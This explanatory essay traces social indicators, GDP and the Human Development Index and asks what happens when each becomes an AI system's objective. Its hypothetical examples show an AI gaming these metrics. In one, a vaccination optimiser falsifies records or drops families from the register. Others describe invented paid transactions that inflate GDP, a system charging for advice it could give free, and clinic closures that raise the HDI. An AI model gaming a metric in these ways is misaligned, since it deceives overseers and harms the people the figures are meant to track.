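# Which measured social outcomes could serve as targets for AI: evidence from the history of social indicators

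## What a social indicator is, and what changes when it becomes a target

A social indicator is a statistic that people use to judge how well a society is doing at something they cannot observe directly, such as health, safety or learning. Examples include crime rates, life expectancy, average school test scores and survey measures of life satisfaction. Reformers in Europe and the United States began using such figures in their arguments in the early nineteenth century. By the 1990s, American states were setting numerical goals for vaccination and teenage births, and some programmes tied money to the results. People can now give an artificial intelligence (AI) system a social indicator and tell it to raise the number. Nobody has done this for long, but governments have long rewarded people for moving social statistics, and using AI this way would bring some of the same problems.

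### A number that stands in for a quality

Cobb and Rixford (1998), in *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, describe an indicator as a number from which one infers a quality. Many official numbers, such as the acreage planted with wheat, are not indicators in this sense, because they report only the quantity measured. One of Cobb and Rixford's examples of a quality is health. Nobody can count a town's health as one counts its inhabitants, but one can ask residents how they feel, look up how often certain diseases occur, or find out how much fat people eat, how much they smoke and how much they exercise. Each of these supports an inference about health that can fail in its own way. People get used to chronic pain and report that they feel fine, doctors miss cases, and a non-smoker can be gravely ill.

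A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for what people actually want. According to Estes (2005), in *Global Change and Indicators of Social Development*, analysts commonly use infant mortality as a proxy for the quality of a health system and the divorce rate as a proxy for family stability. Estes adds that these figures are also direct measures of something, such as infant deaths. Proxies differ a good deal in how much the thing they directly measure matters in itself. A fall in infant deaths is valuable regardless of what it shows about the health system. But a government could bring the divorce rate to zero by banning divorce, without making any family more stable.

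The economist Mancur Olson, who led the first official American attempt at a social report, wanted a stricter definition. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Indicators*, he defined an indicator as a direct measure of welfare, so that if it moves in the right direction "while other things remain equal", people are better off. Crime rates can qualify under this definition, but the number of police officers cannot. Assuming that other things remain equal does little harm while a statistician is only observing the number. Once somebody tries to improve the number, though, other things may not remain equal, and the easiest way to improve it may be to let them get worse.

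### Describing, judging, maximising

In the 1990s, the US federal government was handing welfare programmes to the states and asking for results in return. Brown and Corbett (1997), in *Social Indicators and Public Policy in the Age of Devolution*, sorted the ways officials were using indicators at the time. Some uses were only to describe society or to watch for problems that might need action. Others were to set goals, to hold agencies responsible for reaching them, or to test whether a programme had caused a change. Uses later in this list demand more of the data and bring more political pressure.

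A statistical office can publish the share of two-year-olds with all their vaccinations simply to inform people. Minnesota set a goal for this figure of 90 percent by 2000. A measured outcome like this becomes a target when somebody rewards a person, an agency or an AI system for moving it, for example by making a budget or a job depend on it. The 1996 federal welfare law contained such a target. Brown and Corbett report that it offered a total of up to $100 million to the four or five states that did most to lower the share of births outside marriage, provided that they did not raise the abortion rate. Legislators could rule out this unwanted way of hitting the target because they had foreseen it and could count abortions.

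Brown and Corbett expected misleading claims about results to be most likely where failure has consequences, above all where the people being judged also collect the data. Campbell's law makes the broader claim that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more corrupt it becomes and the more it distorts what it monitors.

An AI system can take a social indicator as its objective, the quantity that its makers train it or its users instruct it to make as large as possible. In machine learning, the method behind today's AI systems, engineers build a program with a very large number of adjustable values instead of writing out the steps it should follow. They let the program produce an output and score that output by some rule. A training procedure then adjusts the values slightly in the direction that would have raised the score, and the process repeats a very large number of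 times. This search for whatever makes the objective largest is called optimisation. A user can also start such a search by telling a trained system in plain words to raise a figure, then leaving it to plan and act.

Suppose a health department makes the vaccination rate the objective of an AI system that sends reminders, schedules clinics and keeps the records. The rate goes up if more children are vaccinated, but also if the system removes families who never reply from the register or records appointments as injections. All three changes count equally towards the objective. A clerk could cheat in the same ways, but usually knows what the rate is for, may fear dismissal, and has limited time. The AI system has its objective and whatever other dispositions its developers managed to train into it, and it can try far more variations than a clerk would.

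### The rise of the indicators movement

The first people to use social statistics systematically wanted to explain social problems. In the 1830s, European physicians and statisticians studying epidemics in industrial cities used the new census data to build causal models that linked disease to poverty. American temperance campaigners were less careful with statistics. Samuel Chipman collected figures from jails and poorhouses in four states to show that drink led to crime and destitution, and other campaigners calculated how many acres of grain went into alcohol. According to Cobb and Rixford, the brewers' association replied that liquor taxes paid for much of the care of the poor.

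Later statisticians grew wary of explanation. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the research for President Hoover's committee on social trends, which published *Recent Social Trends* in 1933. The report ran to more than 1,500 pages on population, health, education and other subjects. Ogburn held that a social report should present the facts and leave out opinion, especially policy advice. Some readers thought the result a crowning achievement of social science, but others, four years into the Great Depression, found almost nothing in it they could use.

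That disagreement continued in later work on social indicators. A descriptive indicator records social conditions, while an analytic indicator is part of a theory of why those conditions exist and so of what might change them. Ogburn's students, who became prominent in the field in the 1960s, mostly took the descriptive approach. Economists had taken the analytic approach, and their standing in Washington rose when the Kennedy tax cut of 1964 seemed to do what their models had predicted. Other social scientists then began to ask for similar statistics and institutions.

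In 1962 NASA paid for a study of how space exploration would affect American life, a project that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes in *Space Exploration and Society*. The researchers found that they had neither the data nor the concepts to detect such effects. Their leader, Raymond Bauer of Harvard, edited *Social Indicators* (1966), the book that launched the social indicators movement. In *Social Indicators and Quality of Life Research*, Noll quotes Bauer's definition of indicators as evidence of "where we stand and are going with respect to our values and goals".

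One of Bauer's co-authors, Albert Biderman, tested how much of that evidence existed. He took 81 national goals that a presidential commission had drawn up in 1960 and looked for data on each in the government's two main collections of statistics. *Social Indicators* (Knezo 1973), a review written for the US Congress, reports that he found data for 59 percent of them. All the goals for health, education and economic growth had data, but only three of the 13 for the arts, the sciences and technology did. Coverage was also poor for goals about democracy and the status of the individual. An optimiser using those collections would have had no data on about two in five of the goals.

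Olson's *Toward a Social Report* came out in January 1969, on the last day of the Johnson administration. Senator Walter Mondale and others wanted to make such reports annual, under a Council of Social Advisers modelled on the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate passed a bill to do this in two successive Congresses, but it never became law. Some of the opposition came from inside the social indicators movement. Eleanor Sheldon, who became president of the Social Science Research Council in 1972, thought it was far too early to steer policy by indicators. She argued that social goals were more ambiguous than economic ones and the theory much weaker, so researchers should first gather better data.

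Sheldon was right about the theory. Her opponents could fairly reply that a government has to act in the meantime, and that decades of description had produced few explanations. AI complicates this dispute because an optimiser can find what moves a number by trial and error, without a theory. But the analytic side wanted to know what changes the condition behind the number, and trial and error on the number alone does not settle that.

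### How the American effort ended

The federal government published three volumes of *Social Indicators* between 1974 and about 1981, then stopped. Political pressure within the Nixon administration had turned the series into chartbooks that presented facts without interpretation. The Social Science Research Council's indicators centre in Washington closed in the same decade. Innes (1989) wrote in *Disappointments and Legacies of Social Indicators* that the social indicators movement had disappointed the people who began it.

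Cobb and Rixford collect the many reasons historians have given for the decline of the social indicators movement. Economic anxiety pushed social questions aside. Politics moved to the right, and distrust of government grew with it. Policymakers found the indicators of limited use. The movement had hoped to copy economists' models, but faith in those models fell when they failed to prevent inflation and unemployment. The movement also lacked a body of theory comparable to economics, a common unit for adding social conditions together, and an agreed method of deciding whether a trend was good or bad.

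Europe provides a rough check on this list. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands went on publishing national social reports even though their statisticians had no common unit either, so the conceptual gaps cannot have ended the American series by themselves. Politics and tight budgets explain the timing better, and the encyclopedia entry *Social Indicators* treats them as the most important immediate causes. The gaps do help explain why the American reports were so hard to use for guiding policy. Bulmer (1989), in *Problems of Theory and Measurement*, observed that standard measures of crime, health or well-being had proved much harder to establish than economic ones.

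A printed report can be useful without a common unit or agreement about trends, because its readers can look over a few dozen charts and make up their own minds. An AI objective has to settle both, because training requires specifying which of two outcomes scores higher.

### Adding up, and telling better from worse

Economists can add haircuts to steel because both have prices. In *Social Policy*, Time reported on Olson's volume and noted that social scientists had no measure of social values akin to the dollar. One candidate was the "utile", a theoretical unit that would let an analyst weigh what people would pay to avoid a supersonic airliner's sonic boom against the plane's economic benefits. But this approach still relies on money, and rich people can pay more for quiet than poor people can.

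The lack of a unit is a practical problem for anyone writing an objective. Imagine one policy that would prevent 100 infant deaths and another, at the same cost, that would prevent 10,000 burglaries. A dashboard, which shows indicators side by side without combining them, can display both and leave the choice to a minister. An optimiser needs something like this:

score = *a* × (infant deaths prevented) + *b* × (burglaries prevented)

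If *a* is 1,000 times *b*, the first policy scores ten times as high as the second. If *a* is only 50 times *b*, the second scores twice as high as the first. The policies are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the weights made the decision. Dropping burglary from the formula is also a choice of weight, because it sets *b* to zero.

Someone must also decide whether each number should go up or down. Noll points out that judging a society by objective statistics requires agreement on which parts of life matter, which conditions are good and bad, and which direction society should move. Knezo called consensus on goals the "basic missing element" in the enterprise.

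Nearly everyone wants less crime, but Biderman argued that a rise in the Crime Index, the FBI's count of reported offences, might be a sign of progress, because the index was highly sensitive to changes that almost everybody would call improvements. If people come to trust the police, for example, they report more crime. When researchers began asking samples of the public whether they had been victims of crime, they found at least twice as much as the police had recorded. With so much crime unrecorded, the index could rise or fall a great deal while crime itself stayed the same.

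Better surveys can fix part of that, but they don't help with interpreting divorce rates. Olson's team noted that the rising divorce rate worried religious leaders, but the married share of the population had also risen since 1940, largely because more people were remarrying. Two readers can accept both figures and still disagree about whether families were doing better. Carley (1979), in *Social Theory and Models in Social Indicator Research*, cites the philosopher Mario Bunge's argument that calling a number an indicator of the quality of life assumes it has some causal link to well-being. No science of well-being existed to support that assumption, so researchers had to rely on common sense, which Bunge called treacherous.

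Some indicators are more exposed to these problems than others. Noll thinks most people would probably count lower unemployment or a higher average level of education as progress, and hardly anyone would dispute that lower infant mortality is good. But this agreement formed when governments could change such numbers only slowly, with blunt tools, and while many people watched. Which statistics would still measure progress reliably if an AI system could influence them much more strongly than a ministry ever could?

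## What GDP counts and what it leaves out

For several decades, governments have used gross domestic product (GDP) more than any other statistic to judge how their countries are doing. GDP is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period, as national accounting rules define it. It is an aggregate statistic, meaning one number that sums or averages over a whole population. It is measured in money, which gives it the common unit that the social indicators movement lacked. GDP is therefore an obvious candidate for an AI objective, but it can include only things that have a price or to which a statistician has assigned one, and this leaves out much of what makes lives go better or worse.

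### How statisticians build GDP

Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $3, and the baker sells the bread to a household for $5. The three sales add up to $9, but the household gets only $5 worth of bread. To avoid counting the wheat three times, statisticians can count the final sale alone. They can also add up each business's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other businesses: 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The businesses pay out the same $5 as wages and rent or keep it as profit, so adding up incomes gives the same answer again. Counting by final spending gives the formula in most textbooks:

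GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Not all of GDP comes from recorded sales. Public school lessons, for example, have no market price, so statisticians value them at what they cost to provide. To compare one year with another, they also remove the effect of rising prices, which gives real GDP.

The production boundary separates activities that count as production from those that do not. Countries draw it by following the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international rulebook. CISStat's *Production Boundary of the SNA* sets out the 2008 version. The boundary includes everything that people produce for others and goods that they make for themselves. It also includes paid domestic work and the housing that homeowners provide to themselves, which statisticians value as if the owners paid rent. It excludes unpaid services within a household. For example,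 a family's home-grown tomatoes count in principle, but its home-cooked dinner counts only if a hired cook makes it.

### Kuznets's warning

At a congressional hearing in 1931, lawmakers asked government and private experts basic questions about the collapsing American economy. According to The Atlantic Monthly's *If the GDP Is Up, Why Is America Down?* (1995), the experts' latest data were rudimentary and two years old. Senator Robert La Follette thought more federal spending would help end the Depression, and he needed better figures to decide where to spend the money. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) describes how his 1932 resolution directed the Commerce Department to estimate national income. The department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research to run the study, and the Senate received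 his report in January 1934.

National income is closely related to GDP, but it includes property income from abroad and subtracts the wear on machines and buildings. In *National Income, 1929-32*, Kuznets concluded that a nation's welfare "can, therefore, scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above". People usually quote this without the words "therefore" and "as defined above". *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, also omits them. It proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators to complement GDP.

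The missing words change the meaning somewhat. "Therefore" refers to two gaps Kuznets had just described: a total does not show how income is divided between people, or how hard or unpleasant the work was. "As defined above" limits the warning to one definition of income. A few paragraphs earlier, Kuznets had written that income per head, adjusted for prices, was "illuminating of movements in the nation's economic welfare". He objected to reading a 30 percent fall in national income as a 30 percent fall in welfare, or thinking that a country with twice the income was twice as well off.

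Kuznets went further three years later, in comments published with Copeland's *Concepts of National Income* (1937). He wanted estimates that left out all spending on armaments, most advertising and much of finance. He also wanted to remove many of the costs of city life, such as subways and expensive housing, because people bore them mainly to earn a living.

Later accounts kept all of these in. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle's explanation that Kuznets was out of tune with his times. The president would soon want a measure of the country's total capacity to produce that did not treat arms spending as a loss of output. During the Second World War, the new accounts helped the United States find unused capacity and produce far more than most people had thought possible.

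In 1934 Kuznets also left out the value that homeowners get from living in their own houses, which the SNA now includes. He left out illegal earnings too, following the criminal law because he did not want to impose his own scale of values. The SNA now counts these earnings in principle if buyer and seller both agree to the deal. Both approaches are defensible, and a country can raise its GDP by switching from Kuznets's to the SNA's.

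### Unpaid work and free time

Kuznets thought that the unpaid services of America's 30 million families must be large enough to change any estimate of national income. He left them out because he saw them as part of family life rather than business life, and because he had no reliable way to value them. He recognized that his figures therefore exaggerated the fall in what Americans produced during the Depression, when families did more for themselves as the market shrank.

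In 1934 the economist Margaret Reid published *Economics of Household Production*, which counts an unpaid activity as production if the household could pay someone else to do it. By this test, cooking and minding children are production, but eating and sleeping are not, because nobody can do them for you.

Reid's test identifies household work but does not put a price on it. An hour that a lawyer spends looking after her own child could be valued at a babysitter's wage or a lawyer's fee, depending on the method. The 2008 SNA gave this difficulty as one reason for leaving such work out. Another was that counting housework as production would classify nearly every adult as employed, which would make the accounts much less useful for studying unemployment. GDP includes homeowners' imaginary rent even though it involves no transaction, so Conversable Economist's *What's the Value of US Household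 Production?* (2017) oversimplifies when it calls the exclusion of housework "just a matter of accounting" on the grounds that GDP requires a market transaction.

In 2016, Benjamin Bridgman, a US government economist, estimated the value of unpaid household work using a domestic worker's wage. Including it would have raised American GDP by 37 percent in 1965, but by only 23 percent in 2014. Over that period women moved into paid jobs, and families bought more of the meals and child care they had once provided themselves. GDP therefore grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than a total that includes household work. The UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the newest SNA, gives such shifts between unpaid and paid work as a reason to measure unpaid work.

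Leisure fails Reid's test, so GDP would exclude it even if statisticians counted all housework. If two countries produce the same amount per hour, but people work 1,800 hours a year in one and 1,400 in the other, the first has a GDP per worker 29 percent higher, though its people may not be better off. Statisticians could value each free hour at the wage a person gives up by not working, but in a recession this would hide the harm of unemployment. Someone who loses a 40-hour-a-week job gains 40 free hours a week, and valuing them at the old wage would exactly cancel out the lost pay.

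### Damage, depletion and distribution

Defensive spending is money that people spend only to prevent or repair harm. The Atlantic Monthly reported in 1995 that Americans were buying about $100 million worth of one brand of steering-wheel lock each year, and that the whole crime-prevention industry took in more than $65 billion. That was a little under 1 percent of GDP at the time, although some of the customers were businesses. When a shop hires a guard, the guard's wage is a cost of running the shop and GDP does not count it separately, but when a household buys a lock, GDP counts the lock as consumption. Kuznets argued that commuters' subway fares are more like a business cost than like spending on leisure.

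It is hard to decide where to stop, because even heating and food protect people from cold and hunger. Copeland considered several ways of correcting national income for socially undesirable practices, but advised against any correction because it was so likely to be arbitrary. Kuznets accepted that his proposal would replace one idea of what is productive with another, but thought the new total would still be a better measure of the services people receive.

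GDP is "gross" because it subtracts nothing for the assets that production uses up, including natural resources. When a country pumps its oil or fishes out its cod, GDP includes the sales but does not deduct the depletion. An oil company, by contrast, can claim a tax allowance as its well runs dry. The 2008 System of National Accounts recorded depletion as a change in the country's assets rather than a cost of production, so depletion did not reduce net domestic product (GDP minus the wear on equipment and buildings) either.

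GDP also treats every dollar alike, whoever receives it. If one rich household gains $100,000 and nine poor ones lose $10,000 each, GDP rises by $10,000. Kuznets noticed that the distribution of income also changes the prices that statisticians use. In a country with a rich upper class, personal services to the rich fetch more than the same services would in a more equal country. To remove this effect, an accountant would have to guess what prices would be if income were distributed differently.

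### Free digital services

People pay nothing to use a search engine, so GDP records no purchase by them. Advertisers pay the search company, but statisticians treat advertising as a cost of producing whatever the advertiser sells. In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the missing benefit by asking Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for money. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, and about $3,600 to go without digital maps.

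These sums are large, but adding them to GDP would be a mistake. GDP values bread at its price, not at what a hungry person would pay rather than go without it. People would also demand enormous sums to give up running water, but GDP includes only their water bills.

### What the 2025 rules change

In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recommended a revised SNA as the international standard. The revision keeps the basic framework of the 2008 version, and according to SNA News' *UNSC Endorses Proposed Changes to SNA* (2024), only four of its twelve conceptual changes affect gross or net domestic product. One of these treats data as an asset. Statisticians will count a company as investing when it collects data to use in production, and will value the data at what it cost to produce. A company with a free app could therefore add to GDP by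 spending more on gathering its users' data, whether or not the app benefits them.

The new SNA also treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, which lowers net domestic product but not GDP. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which manages the SNA for the UN and other international bodies, calls growth in net domestic product the "conceptually preferred" measure of economic growth, to be used alongside GDP growth. The IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) includes trial estimates that subtract the net operating surplus of extractive industries, roughly their profits, as an approximation of depletion. An AI system told to raise net domestic product instead of GDP would gain much less from emptying an oil field, but just as much from turning housework into paid work.

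The revision recommends standard tables on distribution that divide households into tenths by income and wealth. It also encourages countries to keep separate accounts for unpaid household work and free digital services, but headline GDP includes neither. The UN cannot make countries follow these recommendations. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP expects the changes to take years to implement and thinks much of the value of digital services will remain outside the main accounts even then.

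### What AI adds to the problem

AI widens some of these gaps. Suppose the same subscribers pay $20 a month for an AI system in two successive years, while the system becomes far more capable. Real GDP rises only if statisticians treat the improvement as a fall in price, and they then have to decide how big the fall was. Computers pose the same problem, but AI systems improve quickly and have so many uses that it is hard to choose a single measure of quality.

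A second difficulty is that GDP can fall when a free service replaces a paid one. If a free AI system drafts a will that a lawyer would have drafted for $500, the customer gets the will and keeps the $500, but the sale is missing from GDP. GDP recovers only if the customer spends the money on something else or the lawyer finds other work. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) expects the price of an abundant digital good to approach zero even when its benefit is immense, while a scarce or monopolised input may stay expensive and do harm. An AI system told to raise GDP would have a reason to charge for advice that it could give away.

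AI services also cross borders easily. When a clinic in Kenya pays a foreign company to read its X-rays, the payment is an import, and Kenya's GDP includes only the value the clinic itself adds. The company may then book its revenue in a third country. Ireland's GDP rose by roughly a quarter in 2015, but Irish households did not get richer at that rate, because the rise came largely from multinational companies moving assets such as intellectual property there.

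### An optimiser in a very small economy

A hypothetical town has two households and a factory. The factory makes goods worth $100 a week, which the households buy. Each household looks after its own elderly parent without pay. The town's GDP is $100 a week. The town then asks an AI system to make GDP as large as possible, and the system proposes three changes.

First, each household looks after the other's parent and charges $20 a week. The payments cancel out, and the parents get as much care as before, though from people who know them less well. GDP rises by $40 a week.

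Second, the factory stops letting its waste settle in a pond before releasing the water, a precaution that had cost nothing. The river becomes dirty. The town taxes the households $15 a week and pays some of their members to clean the river in the evenings. The river is then as clean as before, the cleaners have less free time, and GDP rises by another $15. GDP rises only because the town pays the cleaners. If the factory hired them itself and kept its prices the same, their wages would be a cost of making its goods, and GDP would not change.

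Third, the system finds a better way to arrange the factory's machines. The factory makes $5 worth of extra goods a week from the same hours and materials.

| Dollars a week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factory goods | 100 | 105 |
| Paid care | 0 | 40 |
| Paid clean-up | 0 | 15 |
| **GDP** | **100** | **160** |
| Unpaid care, valued at the same price | 40 | 0 |
| GDP plus unpaid care | 140 | 160 |
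| GDP plus unpaid care, minus clean-up | 140 | 145 |

GDP has risen by $60, or 60 percent, but only $5 of that is a real gain. The other $55 comes from the first two changes, which left nobody better off. Counting unpaid care removes the false gain from moving care across the production boundary, but the clean-up still counts as growth. Subtracting the clean-up as well leaves the $5. Even this may overstate the gain, because none of the rows counts the evenings that the cleaners lost.

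The care payments are the easiest part to inflate. The households could charge each other $200 as easily as $20, since each gets back what it pays. Statisticians would adjust for a later price increase, but they would have no earlier price to compare with the first one. Income tax discourages such deals and people have little reason to make them, but a system that gets credit for GDP would be rewarded for arranging them.

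Real moves across the boundary usually have more mixed effects than this one. One nursery worker can look after several children at once, which frees their parents to do work they may prefer. Part of the resulting rise in GDP is a real gain. To find out how much, one has to know what the parents had been doing for free.

### The case for GDP

GDP's defenders can fairly reply that it was not designed to measure welfare. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* separates the misuse of GDP as a measure of well-being from its use in managing recessions, where it works well. John Maynard Keynes used Kuznets's figures to estimate that each extra dollar spent by investors or the government raised American national income by about $2.50 in total. On that estimate, a government would need to spend an extra £40 billion to close a £100 billion shortfall in GDP. Adding the value of housework to GDP would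 make this calculation worse, because families do not hire or lay off their members as demand rises and falls.

GDP growth has also helped pay for health systems and schools, and the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP says it has contributed indirectly to longer lives and lower infant mortality. The group wants governments to keep using GDP.

The other part of the defence is that most of GDP comes from prices that buyers paid, while every correction needs a number that a statistician has to choose. Copeland disliked the implication that a "shyster lawyer" who stays within the law contributes exactly as much to national income as he earns. Kuznets replied that the estimates simply define productivity as the ability to fetch a price on a legal market. A statistician who left the lawyer out would be applying a personal judgement that other people could reasonably object to.

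This is a good argument for publishing GDP but a weaker one for maximising it. A price is some evidence of what a thing is worth because the buyer normally gives up something else to pay it. Ruan points out that an AI system can create or intensify the wants it satisfies, in which case a purchase is weaker evidence that the buyer is better off. In the small town, neither household gave up anything to pay for care, so the $20 price was no evidence of what the care was worth. Deals like that are rare when people trade for their own reasons, but they are among the easiest ways for an AI system to raise GDP.

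## How a composite index sets exchange rates between parts of life

Statisticians build a composite index by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators into a single number. This lets them put longevity and income into one figure even though years of life expectancy have no market price. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched the best-known composite index, the Human Development Index (HDI), in 1990 to cover life expectancy, schooling and income. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020.

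The HDI formula implies how much extra income makes up for a lost year of life. People who use the index to compare countries rarely need to know this figure, but an AI system told to raise the HDI would act on it whenever it had to choose between income and longevity.

### How UNDP builds the HDI

The first step in building a composite index is to choose its components. The Human Development Index (HDI) uses longevity, education and income, which, according to an article published by the IMF, were among the few important parts of a good life that many countries measured comparably in 1990. The HDI leaves out safety, leisure and political freedom.

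The second step is to rescale the components, because years and dollars cannot be added together. UNDP sets a minimum and a maximum for each one and converts the actual figure to a number between 0 and 1:

index = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give these bounds:

| Component | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
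| Expected years of schooling | 0 years | 18 years |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 years | 15 years |
| Gross national income per person | $100 | $75,000 |

Expected years of schooling are the years a child starting school now would spend in school if today's enrolment rates lasted. Mean years of schooling are the average number of years that adults aged 25 and over have completed. Gross national income is GDP plus what residents earn from abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country, and UNDP adjusts it for differences in prices between countries. UNDP applies the formula to the natural logarithm (ln) of income because it assumes that each extra dollar does less for people than the one before. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 therefore adds as much to the income index as going from $10,000 to $20,000.

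The last two steps are to weight the parts and combine them. UNDP averages the two schooling figures into one education index, then gives health, education and income equal weight in a geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

In Benin in 2023, life expectancy was 60.8 years, so the health index was (60.8 − 20) ÷ 65, or 0.628. The schooling index was 0.396, and an average income of $3,806 gave an income index of 0.550. The HDI is the cube root of the product of these three, or 0.515. From there, a rise of 0.001 could mean that people live about three months longer or earn about $80 more a year, and the HDI alone does not show which.

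Until 2010, UNDP calculated the Human Development Index as the arithmetic mean of its three indices, so a country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 tied with one scoring 0.7 on everything. The geometric mean that replaced it gives the uneven country 0.62 and the even one 0.7. Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should give more priority to improving health than it did before. With the arithmetic mean, an extra year of life expectancy added the same amount to the index however short people's lives were.

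### The price of a year of life

Suppose life expectancy is *L* years and average income is *Y* dollars. A small increase in life expectancy raises the HDI by a fraction 1 ÷ [3(*L* − 20)] for each year gained. A small increase in income raises it by a fraction 1 ÷ [3*Y*(ln *Y* − ln 100)] for each dollar. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of dollars that have the same effect as one year:

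dollars per year of life expectancy = *Y* × (ln *Y* − ln 100) ÷ (*L* − 20)

In a country where the average income is $1,000 and life expectancy is 60, this comes to 1,000 × 2.303 ÷ 40, or about $58. Where the average income is $50,000 and life expectancy is 80, it is 50,000 × 6.215 ÷ 60, or about $5,180. The formula is exact only for very small changes, so in the poorer country average income would have to rise by about $61 to offset the loss of a whole year of life expectancy. An AI system maximising the HDI there would close rural clinics to pay for a road if the road raised average income by $70 and the closures cut life expectancy by a year.

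UNDP's maximums cancel out of this formula, but its minimums affect the result. If UNDP set the minimum life expectancy at 40 instead of 20, a year of life in the poorer country would be worth $115 in the index instead of $58. UNDP chose 20 because no country had a lower life expectancy in the twentieth century. That is a sensible reason to start the scale there, but it has nothing to do with how much a year of life is worth.

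By the same formula, if an epidemic cut life expectancy in the poorer country from 60 to 45, the geometric mean would raise the value of a year of life from $58 to $92, as Rodríguez wanted. With the arithmetic mean and the same bounds, a year would be worth about $102 both before and after the epidemic. So a year of life in this country has a lower value under the new method than under the old one, even during the crisis. The same is true wherever the income index is lower than the health index, as it is in most poor countries.

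### Ravallion's criticism and the reply

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011), then at the World Bank, calculated the dollar value of a year of life implied by the 2010 index. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its income was barely above UNDP's minimum at the time, which made the logarithmic term in the formula almost zero. Ravallion also found that the switch to a geometric mean had lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

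He accepted that rich people can and do spend more than poor people to live longer, but he asked how far a measure of human development should build in that inequality. He doubted that UNDP had considered this, because its reports had never openly discussed the trade-offs.

Rodríguez replied that Ravallion was misreading the ratio. The HDI is an index of capabilities, the economist Amartya Sen's term for what people are able to do and be, and was not meant to measure how much people value each part of their lives. On this reading, the ratio compares how much income and health each contribute to capabilities. Extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country, so a year of life looks extremely valuable by comparison. Rodríguez also thought the new formula had little practical effect, since it lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI from 64.1 to 62.3 percent of the world figure.

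Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that Rodríguez could not treat trade-offs as irrelevant while praising the new formula for making its components harder to substitute for each other, because substituting one component for another is a trade-off. He preferred Satya Chakravarty's index, which generalises the old HDI and also makes the components imperfect substitutes. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion's version dropped the special treatment of income without giving an ethical reason. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices had more sensible trade-offs but the HDI ranked countries more sensibly. He traced both problems to particular assumptions and showed how to build an index without them.

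Rodríguez's defence is reasonable if people use the HDI only to compare countries. It does not help if someone gives an AI system the HDI as an objective, because the system will trade a year of life for $61 whatever UNDP intends the number to mean. Even as an account of capabilities, a value of 51 cents for a year of life is hard to accept, since people lose all their capabilities when they die.

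### What a maximiser does with the formula

A system that maximises an index will first raise the component that costs least per index point. In Benin, one more expected year of schooling raises the HDI as much as 2.9 more years of life expectancy. If that year of schooling costs less than 2.9 times as much as a year of life expectancy, the system will spend on schooling first. Ravallion's fuller paper, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), found that the new HDI valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

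The system can also choose between two kinds of schooling. Educating today's adults is slow, but expected years of schooling rise as soon as more children enrol, and UNDP lets a gain in one make up for a shortfall in the other within the education index. If Benin raised expected schooling from 10.4 years to the maximum of 18 and nothing else changed, including life expectancy and income, its HDI would rise from 0.515 to 0.594, moving it from UNDP's "low" category to "medium", which starts at 0.550. The children would not need to learn anything, because the HDI includes no test results.

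Once expected schooling reached 18 years, further enrolment would add nothing to the index, and the system would turn to the component that was next easiest to raise. It could also let a component fall back to its maximum without lowering the index. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) gives Türkiye 19.8 expected years of schooling and Brunei an average income of $75,827. Türkiye could lose 1.8 of those years, and Brunei $827 per person, without lowering their HDI. A cap does stop a system from sacrificing health for ever more income. But life expectancy in Hong Kong has already passed 85, and a cap at that age would leave a system no reason to help people there live longer.

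Engineer, King and Roy (2008), in *The human development index as a criterion for optimal planning*, modelled a planner who maximizes the HDI with limited resources. They found that this planner tends to push consumption as low as possible and spend as much as possible on health and education. National income includes spending on hospitals and spending on clothes or holidays equally, so moving money to hospitals helps people live longer without changing the income index. In the model, the income component, which was meant to represent people's standard of living, only distorted the split between health and education.

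One benefit was that the plans tended to be fairly equal, even though the HDI contains no measure of inequality. The model covers only economies rich enough that consumption does not itself affect schooling or life expectancy. In those economies, a system maximising the HDI would give no weight to a good meal or a holiday. In a very poor country, cutting consumption would mean cutting food, so the planner would have to stop sooner.

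### Where weights come from

Because the weights affect a composite index so much, how people choose them matters. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP distinguishes between deriving weights from patterns in the data and setting them on ethical or conceptual grounds.

Principal components analysis, a data-driven method, gives most weight to indicators that rise and fall together. Suppose an index combines ownership of phones, fridges and cars with the murder rate. The three kinds of ownership probably move together across regions, so they get large weights, while murder may get a small one because it follows a different pattern. Fridges would then count for more than murder in the index, even though no statistician judged them more important. An AI system adds another problem if statisticians recalculate the weights each year, because it can change the weights by changing the data.

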